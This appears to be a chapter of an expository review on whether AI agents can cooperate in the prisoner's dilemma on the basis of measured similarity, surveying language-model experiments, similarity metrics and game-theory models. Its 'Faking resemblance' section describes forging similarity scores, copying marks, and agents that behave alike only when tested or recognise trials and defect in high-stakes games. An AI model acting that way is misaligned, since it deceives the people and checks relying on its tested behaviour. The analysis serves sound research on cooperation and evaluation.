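Part of the similarity comes from answering the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20 to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither group collected human answers for comparison.

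Schaeffer and colleagues also had 15 newer models write metaphors about time, and used a language model to record what each answer compared time to. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. The chance that two of these answers picked at random would both be about a river is 72%. But answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, so strong agreement on one request is weak evidence of agreement on another.

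### Arriving at the same answer separately

Agents without a common origin may give similar answers only because they face the same problem and are able to solve it. This could explain why more accurate models make more similar mistakes, if they rule out the same bad answers and choose the same plausible but wrong ones. Such agents could still reach their answers in different ways, and so give different answers once the problem changes slightly.

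Such convergence may not help Alice in the dilemma. Recent models from many companies defect when the prompt doesn't mention similarity, so their choices match almost perfectly. But this match doesn't mean that Bob's agent would cooperate if Alice's did, since any two agents that nearly always defect will match. Hofstadter's superrational players also reach the same choice separately, but each takes that convergence into account when choosing.

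### When copies act differently

Suppose Alice is buying a used car from Bob, and both use the same model to negotiate. She tells her agent to pay as little as possible, and he tells his to get as much as possible. If both agents follow instructions equally well, Alice's will offer a low price and Bob's will ask for a high one. An agent that predicted its copy would act as it does would be wrong here, because the same way of deciding produces different actions in different roles.

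It may still hold for a choice that both roles have in common, such as whether to hold out or split the difference, but only if their positions are alike. A seller with three other buyers waiting can risk holding out when the buyer can't. According to Ballestero and colleagues, Imas and co-authors (2025) found no evidence that using AI made bargaining between buyers and sellers more uniform than bargaining between people.

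Copies in the same role can also make different choices. For example, two copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro with identical payoffs would make opposite choices if one saw a stated similarity of 0% and the other saw 100%. Principals write their own prompts, and Tewolde warns that we cannot assume every participant in an open system gets the same moral instruction.

Memory can also make copies of the same model act differently. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games, mostly over several rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after the other player had cooperated, but less than 5% of the time after a defection. Two copies with different histories may therefore treat the same partner in opposite ways. Differences in tools can have the same effect, for instance if only one copy can look up its partner's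 record.

Two copies of a model can act differently because their outputs are sampled at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a stated similarity of 80%. If two copies each cooperate at that rate and their random draws are independent, they make the same choice in only 58% of games. A score that compared their probabilities of cooperating would rate them as identical, since they have the same policy, but a score based on one move from each might not.

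Ballestero and colleagues found that copies agreed more often at the lowest *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's text is, and less often at the highest. Telling models to think thoroughly before naming an item also reduced agreement between copies, from 57% to 45%, possibly because small random differences can grow during longer reasoning. Lowering the temperature makes an agent more consistent, but it doesn't remove differences caused by prompts or memories.

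If Bob fine-tunes his copy only to write better code, it may also play the dilemma differently. Affonso cites research in which training on a narrow task made models misbehave in unrelated areas, though this doesn't show that such changes usually spread. Alice would have to test the fine-tuned agent on the dilemma, because a description of its extra training would not tell her how it plays.

### Alike in general, different in the dilemma

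Affonso's results also show that overall similarity may reveal little about cooperation. The 25 models had similar scores in coordination games, between 0.62 and 0.85, but in the prisoner's dilemma GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. A model's cooperation rate also did not predict how much it demanded in bargaining.

The company that made a model predicted its cooperation rate better than the model's size or reasoning ability did, but not reliably. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69 and 71.5% of the time, but its two smaller Haiku models did so only about 40% of the time. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7%, and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8%. Some of the largest gaps were between successive versions, such as GPT-4o Mini (50.3%) and GPT-5 Mini (6.3%). These were repeated games, so the rates partly reflect how each model reacts to earlier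 moves and may not hold in a single-round game.

General similarity is an even weaker guide when a principal has something to gain from defecting. Bob gains from changing what his agent does in the dilemma, but not from changing its writing style or its answers to exam questions. His agent is therefore most likely to differ from Alice's on the decision that matters most to her. An average over thousands of other decisions could completely hide that difference.

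### Could a shared learning procedure be the signal?

Alice might look at how Bob produced his agent instead of how it behaves. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that evidence of similar learning procedures could be enough for cooperation.

The argument would resemble the one about signals. Suppose each principal chooses a learning procedure, which includes the starting network, the training data and what the training rewards. The resulting agents cooperate if they see that their procedures were similar and defect otherwise. If Alice switches to a procedure that trains her agent to defect, Bob's agent sees the change and defects too.

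This works only if the procedure reliably produces agents that behave the same way. In the neural-network experiments described earlier, pretraining against copies and random networks did this, but LOLA did not.

The signal must also reveal what a principal does after training. Suppose G = 2 and a training procedure has a 90% chance of producing an agent that cooperates with agents from the same procedure, and a 10% chance of producing one that always defects. If both principals run it once, each has an expected payoff of 1.9. But Alice could secretly run it ten times, which gives her a 65% chance of getting at least one defector. If she submits a defector, her expected payoff rises to 2.8, and Bob's agent still sees that both agents came from the same procedure. It would be even easier for her to prompt her agent to defect. To prevent this, the signal would have to cover selection, later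 fine-tuning and prompts as well as the learning procedure.

The closest experiments test evidence of similarity other than a shared base model or shared training. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that they faced an identical copy, agreement rose by only 1.7 percentage points in the version that rewarded matching, and fell by 2 points in the version that rewarded differing. The models' written reasoning changed much more than their answers. The other language-model experiments described earlier used a statement in the prompt or a record of past behaviour as evidence of similarity.

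These experiments do not settle the conjecture, because the principals could not change how their agents learned in response to what the other side would see. A direct test would let each principal change its agent's learning procedure for its own gain, show the agents only how similar their procedures were, and check whether cooperation lasted.

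## Measuring how similar two agents are

Two agents with the same training can still play differently, because a principal can change an agent afterwards. An alternative to relying on shared training is to measure the finished agents. A *grounded score* is a similarity score computed from the agents' observed behaviour or internals, rather than asserted.

Alice needs a score that predicts whether Bob's agent will make the same choice as hers in the decision they face. The score must account for how each agent responds to the score itself. Suppose two language models give the same answer to every exam question, but one starts to cooperate at a stated similarity of 60% and the other at 80%. If both see a score of 70%, the first cooperates and the second defects. The exam could not have revealed this difference, because none of its questions mentioned a similarity score.

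The score also has to meet different requirements depending on why the agents cooperate. If they cooperate because their choices are correlated, the score has to reflect how closely those choices are linked. If they cooperate because the score serves as a signal, it has to change when a principal makes its agent less cooperative.

### Agreement on a test

The simplest measure is the share of test questions that two agents answer the same way. The same share can indicate more or less similarity depending on the test, because agents agree by chance more often on some tests than on others. Kundu and colleagues calculated that two agents answering at random would agree on about 49% of questions in MoralChoice, a set of moral dilemmas with two options each, and 25% in TRAIT, a personality test with four options per question. Such agents would agree on 0% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a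 set of very hard academic questions that often require a short written answer.

A standard correction for chance is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The result is 0 if two agents agree no more often than expected and 1 if they always agree. Two agents that agree 80% of the time score 0.60 on MoralChoice and 0.73 on TRAIT.

Random answering is a low bar, however, since capable models often agree because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore adjust for accuracy too. Suppose each question has n options, and the two models give the right answer with average probabilities p and q. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree with probability

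pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(n − 1).

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. Goel and colleagues use this as the expected agreement in the formula above. For the observed agreement, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add the products, and average the sums over all questions. They call the resulting measure *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement*, or CAPA.

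On questions with four options, two models that are each 90% accurate should agree 81% of the time even if their mistakes are unrelated. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their CAPA is 0.46. For two models that are each 50% accurate, the expected agreement is only 33%, so 90% agreement gives a CAPA of 0.85. An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each model was right or wrong, so it counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

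Agreement can be just as misleading in the dilemma, even though it has no right answer. The two unrelated agents match in about 90% of games because each defects 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a long-established statistic, corrects for this by calculating how much agreement to expect by chance, given how often each agent gives each answer. For these agents the expected agreement is also about 90%, so the corrected score is 0. If both agents always defect, the formula divides zero by zero and the score is undefined, and there is no way to tell from such a record whether their choices are linked.

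How often two models agree may also depend on wording. *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models* (2023) compares how often models agree on ordinary inputs and on altered versions. The same check would be useful for the dilemma, since replacing "similar" with "different" changed some models' choices much more than others'.

CAPA does predict how favourably one model judges another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers to 8,707 questions were correct, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%. A judge that shares another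 model's mistake may mark it as correct, so this result doesn't show that similar models would cooperate in a game.

### Distance between policies

A more direct approach is to compare what the agents would do at each possible score. The networks in the high-dimensional dilemma of *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* saw a score of this kind:

the average of D(π₁(y, x), π₂(y, x)), plus noise,

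where D is the distance between the two policies' outputs, x is an ordinary input and y is a made-up difference score.

The average can still miss the one difference that matters. Suppose Alice's agent cooperates whenever the stated similarity is at least 60%, and Bob's agent does the same, except that it defects at 90%. Compared at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, they agree at ten of eleven levels, or about 91%. If both agents then see this result rounded to 90%, Alice's agent cooperates and Bob's defects.

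Using the largest difference instead of the average would catch this, but it would also rate two agents as completely different because of a single level that may never come up.

Kundu and colleagues designed a version for language models. They give each model the rules of the game and a stated level of similarity, and ask how likely it is to take each action. They repeat this for levels from 0 to 100%, then compare the two models' probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence and correct the result for chance. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and highest for distributions with no action in common. Of the measures they describe, this one comes closest to what Alice needs.

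### A model's own judgement

An agent could also judge for itself how similar its partner is. In another of Kundu and colleagues' methods, a model sees the other model's test answers, written reasoning, or both, but not its own answers, and rates their similarity from 0 to 100. The prompt mentions an upcoming game, but not that the model will get its own rating back as the similarity score.

This method needs no formula and can cover reasoning as well as answers. But the judge has to predict how it would have answered the questions itself, and it may mistake a familiar style of explanation for a shared way of deciding.

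### Similarity of internal activations

*Representational similarity* is how alike two networks' internal activations are on the same inputs. Activations are the numbers a network's units produce as it processes an input. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares which inputs produce similar activations in each network. Comparing activations unit by unit doesn't work, because the networks may have different numbers of units and their units need not correspond. The simplest form of CKA has four steps.

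1. Run the same texts through both networks and record the activations.
2. Subtract each unit's average over all the texts.
3. For each network, make a grid with a row and a column for every text. To fill in an entry, multiply each unit's activations for the two texts and add up the products.
4. Multiply the matching entries of the two grids and add up the results. Divide by the product of the grids' sizes, where a grid's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

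If the grids are K and L, then CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖). *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes this as the cosine of the angle between the grids. CKA runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose three tiny networks have one unit each and produce these activations.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Network B** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
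| **Network C** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

After subtracting the averages, A has 1, 0 and −1, B has −10, 0 and 10, and C has 1, −1 and 0. Every entry in B's grid is 100 times the matching entry in A's, so A and B have a CKA of 1 despite their differences in scale and direction.

The rows of A's grid are (1, 0, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). The rows of C's are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The top left corner is the only position where both grids have a nonzero entry, so the products of matching entries add up to 1. Each grid has a size of 2, so the CKA of A and C is 1/(2 × 2) = 1/4.

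This result depends on the texts. If we replace text 3 with one for which A's activation is again 1 but C's is −1, the CKA of A and C rises from 0.25 to 1, although neither network has changed.

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) applied CKA to 23 language models with publicly available weights. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and averaged the results. By this measure even an exact copy scores below 1, because layers within a model differ from one another. The highest score, 0.92, was for Phi-4 paired with itself. They also tried matching each layer with its closest counterpart, which gives exact copies a score of 1.

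Both methods gave their lowest score, 0.106 and 0.288 respectively, to a pair of models from the same family, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, although models in the same family were usually more alike. The researchers also used four sets of texts: Wikipedia articles, two sets of mathematics problems and a set of questions that test truthfulness. The scores from Wikipedia articles and from one of the mathematics sets agreed relatively poorly.

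CKA requires access to both networks' internals, which companies often keep private. It can also miss a change in the prompt. If Bob tells his agent to defect, its activations on Wikipedia articles stay the same unless the test includes his instructions. A low score also doesn't prove that two networks behave differently. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), networks trained on the same task had activations that differed according to their architecture.

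### Ten sources for the same number

Kundu and colleagues repeated their earlier experiment with ten different explanations of the similarity score to see whether its source affects how models respond. They again chose the percentages themselves, but this time they told each model that the score came from a particular test both players had taken.

Seven of the tests already existed. They were MoralChoice, TRAIT, Humanity's Last Exam, and tests of decision theory (the Newcomb-like questions described earlier), everyday dilemmas, utilitarian views and career interests, such as how much the model would like to drive a bus. The researchers created the eighth, which compared how models respond to similarity scores. In the other two, an outside process rolled a die or tossed a coin for each player, so the results didn't depend on either model.

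The prompt described the tests, gave sample questions and told the models to think hard about how important the test was for their decision. The choice of test still made little difference. The models began to cooperate at slightly lower scores when the test concerned decision theory, responses to similarity or expert knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than the others, but in much the same way for every test. It no longer returned to defection at the highest scores, and it cooperated at high rates from a score of 60% upwards.

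Gemini 3 Flash and Claude cooperated more as the score rose, even when it came from dice or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised these scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. Reasonable doubt that the tosses were random might explain this cooperation at 100%, since two fair coins have about one chance in 10³⁰ of matching on all 100 tosses. It can't explain why Gemini and Claude responded to lower scores.

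Kundu and colleagues compare this with research in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday. The practical problem for Alice is that a high score may lead an agent to cooperate even if the score is not evidence of what the other agent will do.

### Measured scores and the games that followed

Kundu and colleagues then measured similarity between five models, the four just mentioned plus GPT-5.4 mini. They ran each model several times on 150 questions from each of four tests. They scored each pair both by how often the answers agreed and by asking the models to judge each other.

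The scores were all between 62% and 99%, except for answer agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, which was much lower. Two models that get a hard written-answer question wrong will seldom give the same wrong answer, so the low agreement may reflect the difficulty of the questions more than a difference in how the models would play a game.

When models judged one another on the same exam, they gave high similarity scores. The scores depended more on which model was judging than on the test or the model being judged. Showing only the answers lowered the scores, especially on TRAIT, but showing only the reasoning made little difference. The written reasoning therefore seems to have made the models consider themselves so alike.

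Finally, the models played the one-shot dilemma with G = 2, seeing only the measured score. The table gives their average payoffs. In this game, an average of 1.73 means that 73% of choices were cooperative.

| Test | Answer agreement | Judged from answers and reasoning | Judged from answers only | Judged from reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MoralChoice** | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| **TRAIT** | 1.71 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
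| **Newcomb-like questions** | 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | 1.02 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1.57 |

The choice of test mattered a great deal here, because different tests produced different similarity percentages. It hardly mattered when the researchers picked the percentages themselves. In the same game, the same five models cooperated 71% of the time when similarity was measured by agreement on personality questions, and 2% of the time when it was measured by agreement on exam questions.

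The averages may also hide exploitation. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every stated similarity in the earlier experiment, but its measured similarity to the other models was high too. If it kept defecting and all five models made equally many choices, the average payoff would be highest when the other four always cooperated. That maximum is 1.80, which is also the highest figure in the table. GPT-5.4 mini would then get 3 from each game against another model, and its partner would get 0.

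### Comparison with contracts, mediators and repeated play

Similarity scores are one way to get language models to cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four others on six models in four games, including the dilemma with G = 2.

- **Contracts.** The players can agree on payments to each other that depend on their actions.
- **Mediation.** Each player can let a mediator choose for it. The mediator's plan is public and can depend on who else has delegated.
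- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see their new partner's record. In one version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.

The models themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on them. On the 0-to-1 cooperation scale used earlier, contracts averaged 0.80 over all four games, mediation 0.70, repetition 0.59, and the two versions of reputation 0.32 and 0.23.

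When Kundu and colleagues compared their results with these averages, agreement on MoralChoice or TRAIT came second, just above mediation, and the best of the models' own judgements was level with contracts. But their results come only from the prisoner's dilemma, where the models in CoopEval did better than in the other games. Comparing payoffs in that game alone gives a less favourable ranking.

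| Method | Average payoff in the dilemma |
|---|---|
| Contracts | 1.84 |
| Mediation | 1.83 |
| Similarity judged from reasoning on TRAIT (the best result) | 1.80 |
| Repetition | 1.77 |
| Answer agreement on MoralChoice | 1.73 |
| Answer agreement on TRAIT | 1.71 |
| Answer agreement on Newcomb-like questions | 1.43 |
| Reputation | 1.41 and 1.36 |
| No method | 1.10 |
| Answer agreement on Humanity's Last Exam | 1.02 |

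By this measure, most similarity scores did worse than repetition, though many did better than reputation. Even this comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models. CoopEval included GPT-4o, which often failed to use the mediator, and Kundu and colleagues included GPT-5.4 mini, which did not respond to similarity.

The methods also differ in how they deal with a defector. Tewolde and colleagues simulated populations in which users switched to whichever models earned more. In the dilemma, average payoffs rose to 2.00 with contracts and mediation and 1.98 with repetition. Kundu and colleagues did not run such a simulation. In one, if their other models kept cooperating with GPT-5.4 mini because of a high similarity score, it would earn more than they did and take over the population. To prevent this, the scores would have to fall when a model defects in the dilemma, and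 scores from personality or moral questions don't.

### Predicting a choice and influencing it

A score can therefore influence what agents do without predicting it. The evidence for scores based on answer agreement and on models' own judgements shows only that models cooperated after seeing high scores, not that models with high scores would have made similar choices without seeing them.

That would be hard to test in the plain dilemma, because nearly all recent models defect when the prompt doesn't mention similarity, so there is little variation to predict. It would be better to test whether two models' agreement on moral or personality questions predicts how closely their behavior matches at each level of similarity stated in the prompt. The high scores for GPT-5.4 mini suggest that such agreement may not predict this.

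There is better evidence that activation similarity predicts how language models play together. Potter and colleagues computed it independently of the games and found that more similar pairs cooperated more successfully. However, their games were not one-shot dilemmas, and some mainly rewarded players for anticipating each other.

Policy distance predicts behaviour more directly because it compares the agents' choices, as long as the comparison covers the scores the agents will see. In the experiments with small networks, it also supported some cooperation when each side trained for its own gain. For language models, the closest equivalent is comparing their responses to each stated similarity. Kundu and colleagues used this comparison as one of ten explanations for a similarity score they had chosen, but did not include it among the four tests whose measured scores the models saw before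 playing.

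## Faking resemblance

If Alice's agent cooperates with agents like itself, Bob has a reason to make his agent seem like hers. With G = 2, he gets 2 if the agents really are alike and both cooperate, but 3 if hers cooperates by mistake and his defects. He could forge the score her agent sees, copy a visible mark such as the name of a model, or build an agent that behaves like hers wherever someone measures it and defects in the actual game. In the last case, even a correctly computed score would be misleading.

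### Forging the score

An appendix to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* adds forgery to its main example of the difference game, in which each agent sees the distance between the two cut-offs plus noise between 0 and 1. With probability p, an agent sees this true score. Otherwise the other side has replaced it with 0, the distance between identical policies. Nobody notices a failed attempt, so both principals may as well always try to forge the score.

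The paper prints the condition for cooperation as Gp ≥ 0, which is always true and presumably a misprint, but we can derive a condition directly. Suppose both principals submit a cut-off of 1. Neither a true score nor a forged one then exceeds the cut-off, so both agents always cooperate and each principal gets G. If Bob switches to a policy that always defects, Alice's agent defects when it sees the true score and cooperates when it sees a forged one. Bob gets 1 for defecting plus G whenever her agent cooperates, which averages 1 + G(1 − p). He therefore gains nothing by switching if Gp ≥ 1.

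If Bob lowers his cut-off only slightly, both his gain and his loss shrink in proportion to p, because a forged score of 0 still makes either agent cooperate. Full cooperation therefore still needs the earlier condition, G ≥ 2, as well as pG ≥ 1.

With G = 3, cooperation requires the true score to get through at least a third of the time. If it gets through 90% of the time, always defecting earns Bob 1.3, compared with 3 from cooperating. At 50%, defecting earns him 2.5, and at 20% it earns him 3.4, so cooperation breaks down. Block and Levine's model has the same threshold when there are no false alarms, because a forged score has the same effect as a missed difference.

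Forgery also rules out some of the equilibria with less cooperation. Without forgery, any shared cut-off between 0 and 1 is stable. With forgery, when G = 3 and p = 1/2, a shared cut-off must be at least 1/2 to be stable. At 0.2, for example, each agent cooperates 60% of the time and each principal gets 2.2, but Bob would get 2.5 by always defecting.

The condition is stricter if only Bob can forge. Suppose again that G = 3 and p = 1/2, and that Alice's cut-off is 1. Bob submits a cut-off of 1/2, so his agent, which always sees the true score, always defects. Alice's agent cooperates 75% of the time, because it always cooperates when it sees a forged score and does so half of the time when it sees the true one. Bob gets 3.25. To prevent this, pG must be at least 2, so Alice's agent must see the true score at least two thirds of the time. When both sides forge, Bob gains less from this trick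 because his own agent also sees forged zeros and cooperates.

In this model, an agent that defected at a score of exactly 0 would catch every forgery, because noise makes a true score of 0 almost impossible. But the forger could easily choose a number that two identical agents might really get. Some current language models cooperated more at high scores even when the prompt said the scores came from dice or coin tosses, so with them the forger might not even need a plausible source for the number.

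### Copying a mark

Biologists know a similar problem from *green-beard genes*. Richard Dawkins imagined a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and also makes them help anyone else who has one. Carriers help one another, so the gene spreads. But a mutant that has the beard and doesn't help others still receives help, so the arrangement lasts only while the beard and the behaviour go together. Oesterheld and colleagues cite reports of real green-beard genes in fire ants, a social amoeba and yeast.

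Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, simulated 100 agents, each with a tolerance and a tag, which was a number between 0 and 1. Agents could see only each other's tags. In every generation, each agent met three others at random and could give up 0.1 points to give the other agent 1 point, which corresponds to G = 10. It did so if their tags differed by no more than its tolerance. Agents with higher scores had more offspring, which inherited both the tag and the tolerance, apart from occasional mutations.

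Agents donated in 73.6% of meetings over 30,000 generations. Most of the time, a large group with nearly the same tag dominated the population. Occasionally, a mutant appeared whose tag was close enough to attract donations but whose tolerance was too low for it to donate to most of the group. Its offspring took over, and donations fell sharply. Donations recovered once these offspring were common enough to meet often, because they shared a tag and donated to each other. When the cost of donating rose to 0.5, which corresponds to G = 2, the donation rate fell to 25%.

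The offspring of a cheat had to help one another, because a tolerance could not fall below 0 and so two agents with identical tags always donated. When critics let agents refuse even an exact match, the donation rate dropped to about 1.5%. Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt the model and changed the rule so that the difference in tags had to be strictly smaller than the tolerance. Donations disappeared. When they kept the original rule but added a little noise to the tags that offspring inherited, the rate fell from 74% to 4%. They concluded that the model shows only that cooperation can arise among exact copies that are forced to help each other, which is a narrower result than its title suggests.

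Tags can still support cooperation despite this criticism, because new cooperative groups can replace those that defectors ruin. Simulations that included agents that never donate still produced some cooperation, as long as mutation did not create such agents too often. The amount of cooperation depended on how much donors gave up and the number of meetings, among other things. This does not help Alice much, because she has to decide about one agent, not the average over thousands of generations. Inheritance at least tied tags to behaviour for a while in the simulations, but the name an agent gives has no such tie to what it will do, since Bob can tell any model to introduce itself as a copy of Alice's.

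In other games, a mark that anyone can copy may still be reliable. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, considered populations stuck in the worse of two stable outcomes. Mutants can break out by using a "secret handshake", a signal that doesn't affect payoffs. In the earlier stag hunt, suppose everyone hunts hare and gets 3. The mutants hunt stag with anyone who gives the signal and hare with everyone else. They get 5 from each other and 3 from the others, so they spread. An impostor who gives the signal but hunts hare with a mutant gets 3 instead of 5. In the dilemma, though, an impostor who gives the signal and defects gets G + 1 instead of the G that an honest signaller gets.

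In Levine and Pesendorfer's model, a population that learns by imitation ends up cooperating when recognition is perfect, but not when one of the available strategies can pass for any other.

Impostors do less damage when they are worse at passing as cooperators. In the 2007 published version of their paper, Levine and Pesendorfer found that long-run outcomes are more efficient when players have more accurate information. In their theory, cooperation prevails in the dilemma if cooperators earn more than defectors when each group makes up half of the population. If G = 3, and cooperators always recognise one another but mistake a defector for a cooperator with probability q, then in such a population a cooperator averages (4 − q)/2 and a defector (2 + 3q)/2. Cooperation therefore prevails if q is below one half. If defectors pass as cooperators 60% of the time, they average 1.9 and cooperators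 1.7.

Cooperation was easier to sustain in the difference game with two-sided forgery, where, with G = 3, it survived forgeries that succeeded up to two thirds of the time. In that game, cooperating only had to be the better choice for a principal facing a conditional cooperator. In a population that learns by imitation, cooperators also have to do well when half the agents they meet are trying to exploit them.

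### Behaving alike only where it is measured

Bob may not have to falsify anything if the comparison covers situations that seldom arise, because he can concentrate his defections on the scores that are likely to arise. This is why the straight-line policies of the difference game needed G to be at least 1 + aK/ε. Here a is the score at which the policies stop cooperating, K is the top of the range over which Oesterheld and colleagues averaged the gap between two policies, and ε is the most that noise can add.

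Let a = 1, K = 2 and ε = 1/2. Two identical agents see scores between 0 and 1/2, where they cooperate 75% of the time on average. But the comparison covers their behaviour at every score from 0 to 2, so three quarters of it concerns scores they never see when they play each other.

Suppose Bob makes his agent 20 percentage points less likely to cooperate at scores between 0.05 and 0.55, and changes nothing else. That interval covers a quarter of the range, so the average gap between the two agents is only 0.05. Both agents now see scores 0.05 higher, which fall in the interval Bob changed. The higher scores alone make each agent 5 points less likely to cooperate. Alice's agent therefore drops from 75% to 70%, while Bob's also loses the 20 points and drops from 75% to 50%. With G = 3, Bob's payoff rises from 2.5 to 2.6.

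In general, if Bob increases the average gap by d, Alice's agent cooperates less by d/a, which costs him Gd/a. His own agent cooperates less by the same d/a, and also by dK/ε because he has packed a change spread over a range of K into a range of ε. He gains nothing if

G/a ≥ 1/a + K/ε, or G ≥ 1 + aK/ε.

With these numbers, G has to be at least 5. At G = 5, Bob's trick leaves his payoff at exactly 4.

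One fix is to compare the policies only at scores that will come up. If K were just above 1/2 instead of 2, a G slightly above 2 would be enough. With a steeper policy, such as a = 0.6, the required G falls from 5 to 3.4, but two identical agents cooperate only 58% of the time.

### Unpredictable tests

Alice could keep the test secret and draw its questions at random, so Bob can't train his agent to give the expected answers. But a random test can include as many irrelevant cases as a fixed one. If the scorer in the example above checks the policies at randomly chosen scores between 0 and 2, the expected gap is still 0.05. The test has to consist mostly of cases like the game the agents will play.

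The trial also has to be hard to recognise. If an agent can tell a trial from the real game, it can cooperate in every trial and defect afterwards. If it can't, it will defect about as often in trials as in real games. Over 20 trials, an agent that defects 10% of the time has an 88% chance of defecting at least once, but an agent that defects 1% of the time has only an 18% chance.

Rare defections may matter most, because Bob has the strongest incentive to defect when the stakes are high. An agent that defects only in games worth millions will pass any number of trials with small stakes. To catch it, Alice would have to convince it that a trial was worth millions.

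### Proof of which model is running

Instead of testing Bob's agent, Alice could ask for proof that it is the same as hers. One way to provide this is *attestation*, in which secure hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key. Alice can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with her own agent's, without seeing Bob's files. If they match, she has the evidence of identical code that the equal-code program needed, and neither side has published any code.

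The proof must cover more than the agents' weights, since exact copies must match in other ways too, as Kundu and colleagues noted. If the fingerprint covers just the weights, Bob can write "always defect" in the prompt. If it covers the prompt but not the agent's memory, he can put the instruction there. He could also run a perfect copy of Alice's agent, ignore its answer and submit "defect" instead, so the proof must also cover the path from the agent's decision to the submitted move.

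A fingerprint that covers everything has the same weakness as the equal-code program, which a stray comment could defeat. Any difference changes the fingerprint, and comparing fingerprints doesn't reveal whether the difference matters. Agents that work for different people will nearly always have different prompts and memories. Alice and Bob could agree on a shared component that only decides whether to cooperate, and have the hardware attest to that component. But Bob's copy still gets its description of the game from the rest of his agent, which he controls. If his agent can give it a false description, the component may return the move he wants even when it runs exactly as agreed.

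### Trusted mediators

The score could instead come from a trusted mediator, as Oesterheld and colleagues suggested. The mediator could inspect both agents in confidence, compare them on the decision at hand, and run the inspected versions itself so nobody can swap them. Bob would have to deceive or bribe the mediator to forge a score. In the forgery model, p is then the probability that the mediator reports the truth.

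A mediator could also fine failed attempts at forgery, which go unpunished in that model. When only Bob could forge, with G = 3 and p = 1/2, forging earned him 3.25 instead of 3. Half of his attempts fail, so a fine of more than 0.5 for each failure would make honesty the better choice.

But principals who trust a mediator this much may not need a similarity score. They could let the mediator choose their moves or have it enforce a contract, which led to higher payoffs in the earlier comparison of language models. A score is more useful if the mediator can inspect the agents but has no power over the game.

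### Inferring similarity from behaviour

Alice's agent could also ignore claims and certificates and judge Bob's agent by its past actions. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed a strategy of this kind called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own payoff fully and the other player's payoff in proportion to B, its belief that the other player values payoffs in the same way:

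own payoff + B × other player's payoff.

In the dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by G, so the strategy cooperates when B is above 1/G. It starts with B at 50% and updates B after every action it sees, allowing for the chance that an action was a mistake.

Suppose G = 3, players make mistakes 2.5% of the time, and the other player is either a Bayesian Reciprocator (50%), selfish (25%) or an unconditional altruist (25%). If the other player refuses to cooperate on its first move, B falls to about 2.5%. If it cooperates, B rises only to about 66%, because an altruist would have done the same. The update also depends on what the other player had reason to believe. If the player using the strategy refused first, the other player's refusal may be justified retaliation, so B falls much less.

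A visible mark can affect only the starting belief. If a fake mark on Bob's agent raises B to 90%, one refusal lowers B to about 19%, below the one third needed for cooperation. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore argue that the strategy's behaviour is a signal that "cannot be faked or imitated without adopting it".

In simulated populations, the strategy did better than selfish players and most of the well-known strategies for repeated dilemmas, and it kept cooperation going at error rates two to three times as high as those strategies could tolerate. But it needs behaviour to learn from. In populations of ten, with varied games instead of a fixed dilemma, selfish players won if each pair met fewer than three times in private. When each pair met only once, cooperation depended on other players watching, and it broke down if those observers misperceived at least 7.5% of actions. The strategy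 therefore can't replace a similarity score in a one-shot game between strangers whose earlier games nobody saw.

A long record of cooperation doesn't rule out an impostor. The Bayesian Reciprocator can recognise only the kinds of player it considers possible. If these don't include an agent that cooperates in a hundred small games so that it can defect in a large one, it will mistake such an agent for one of its own kind. The more certain it becomes, the more it will give up to help the other player, so the impostor does best to wait until the stakes are large.

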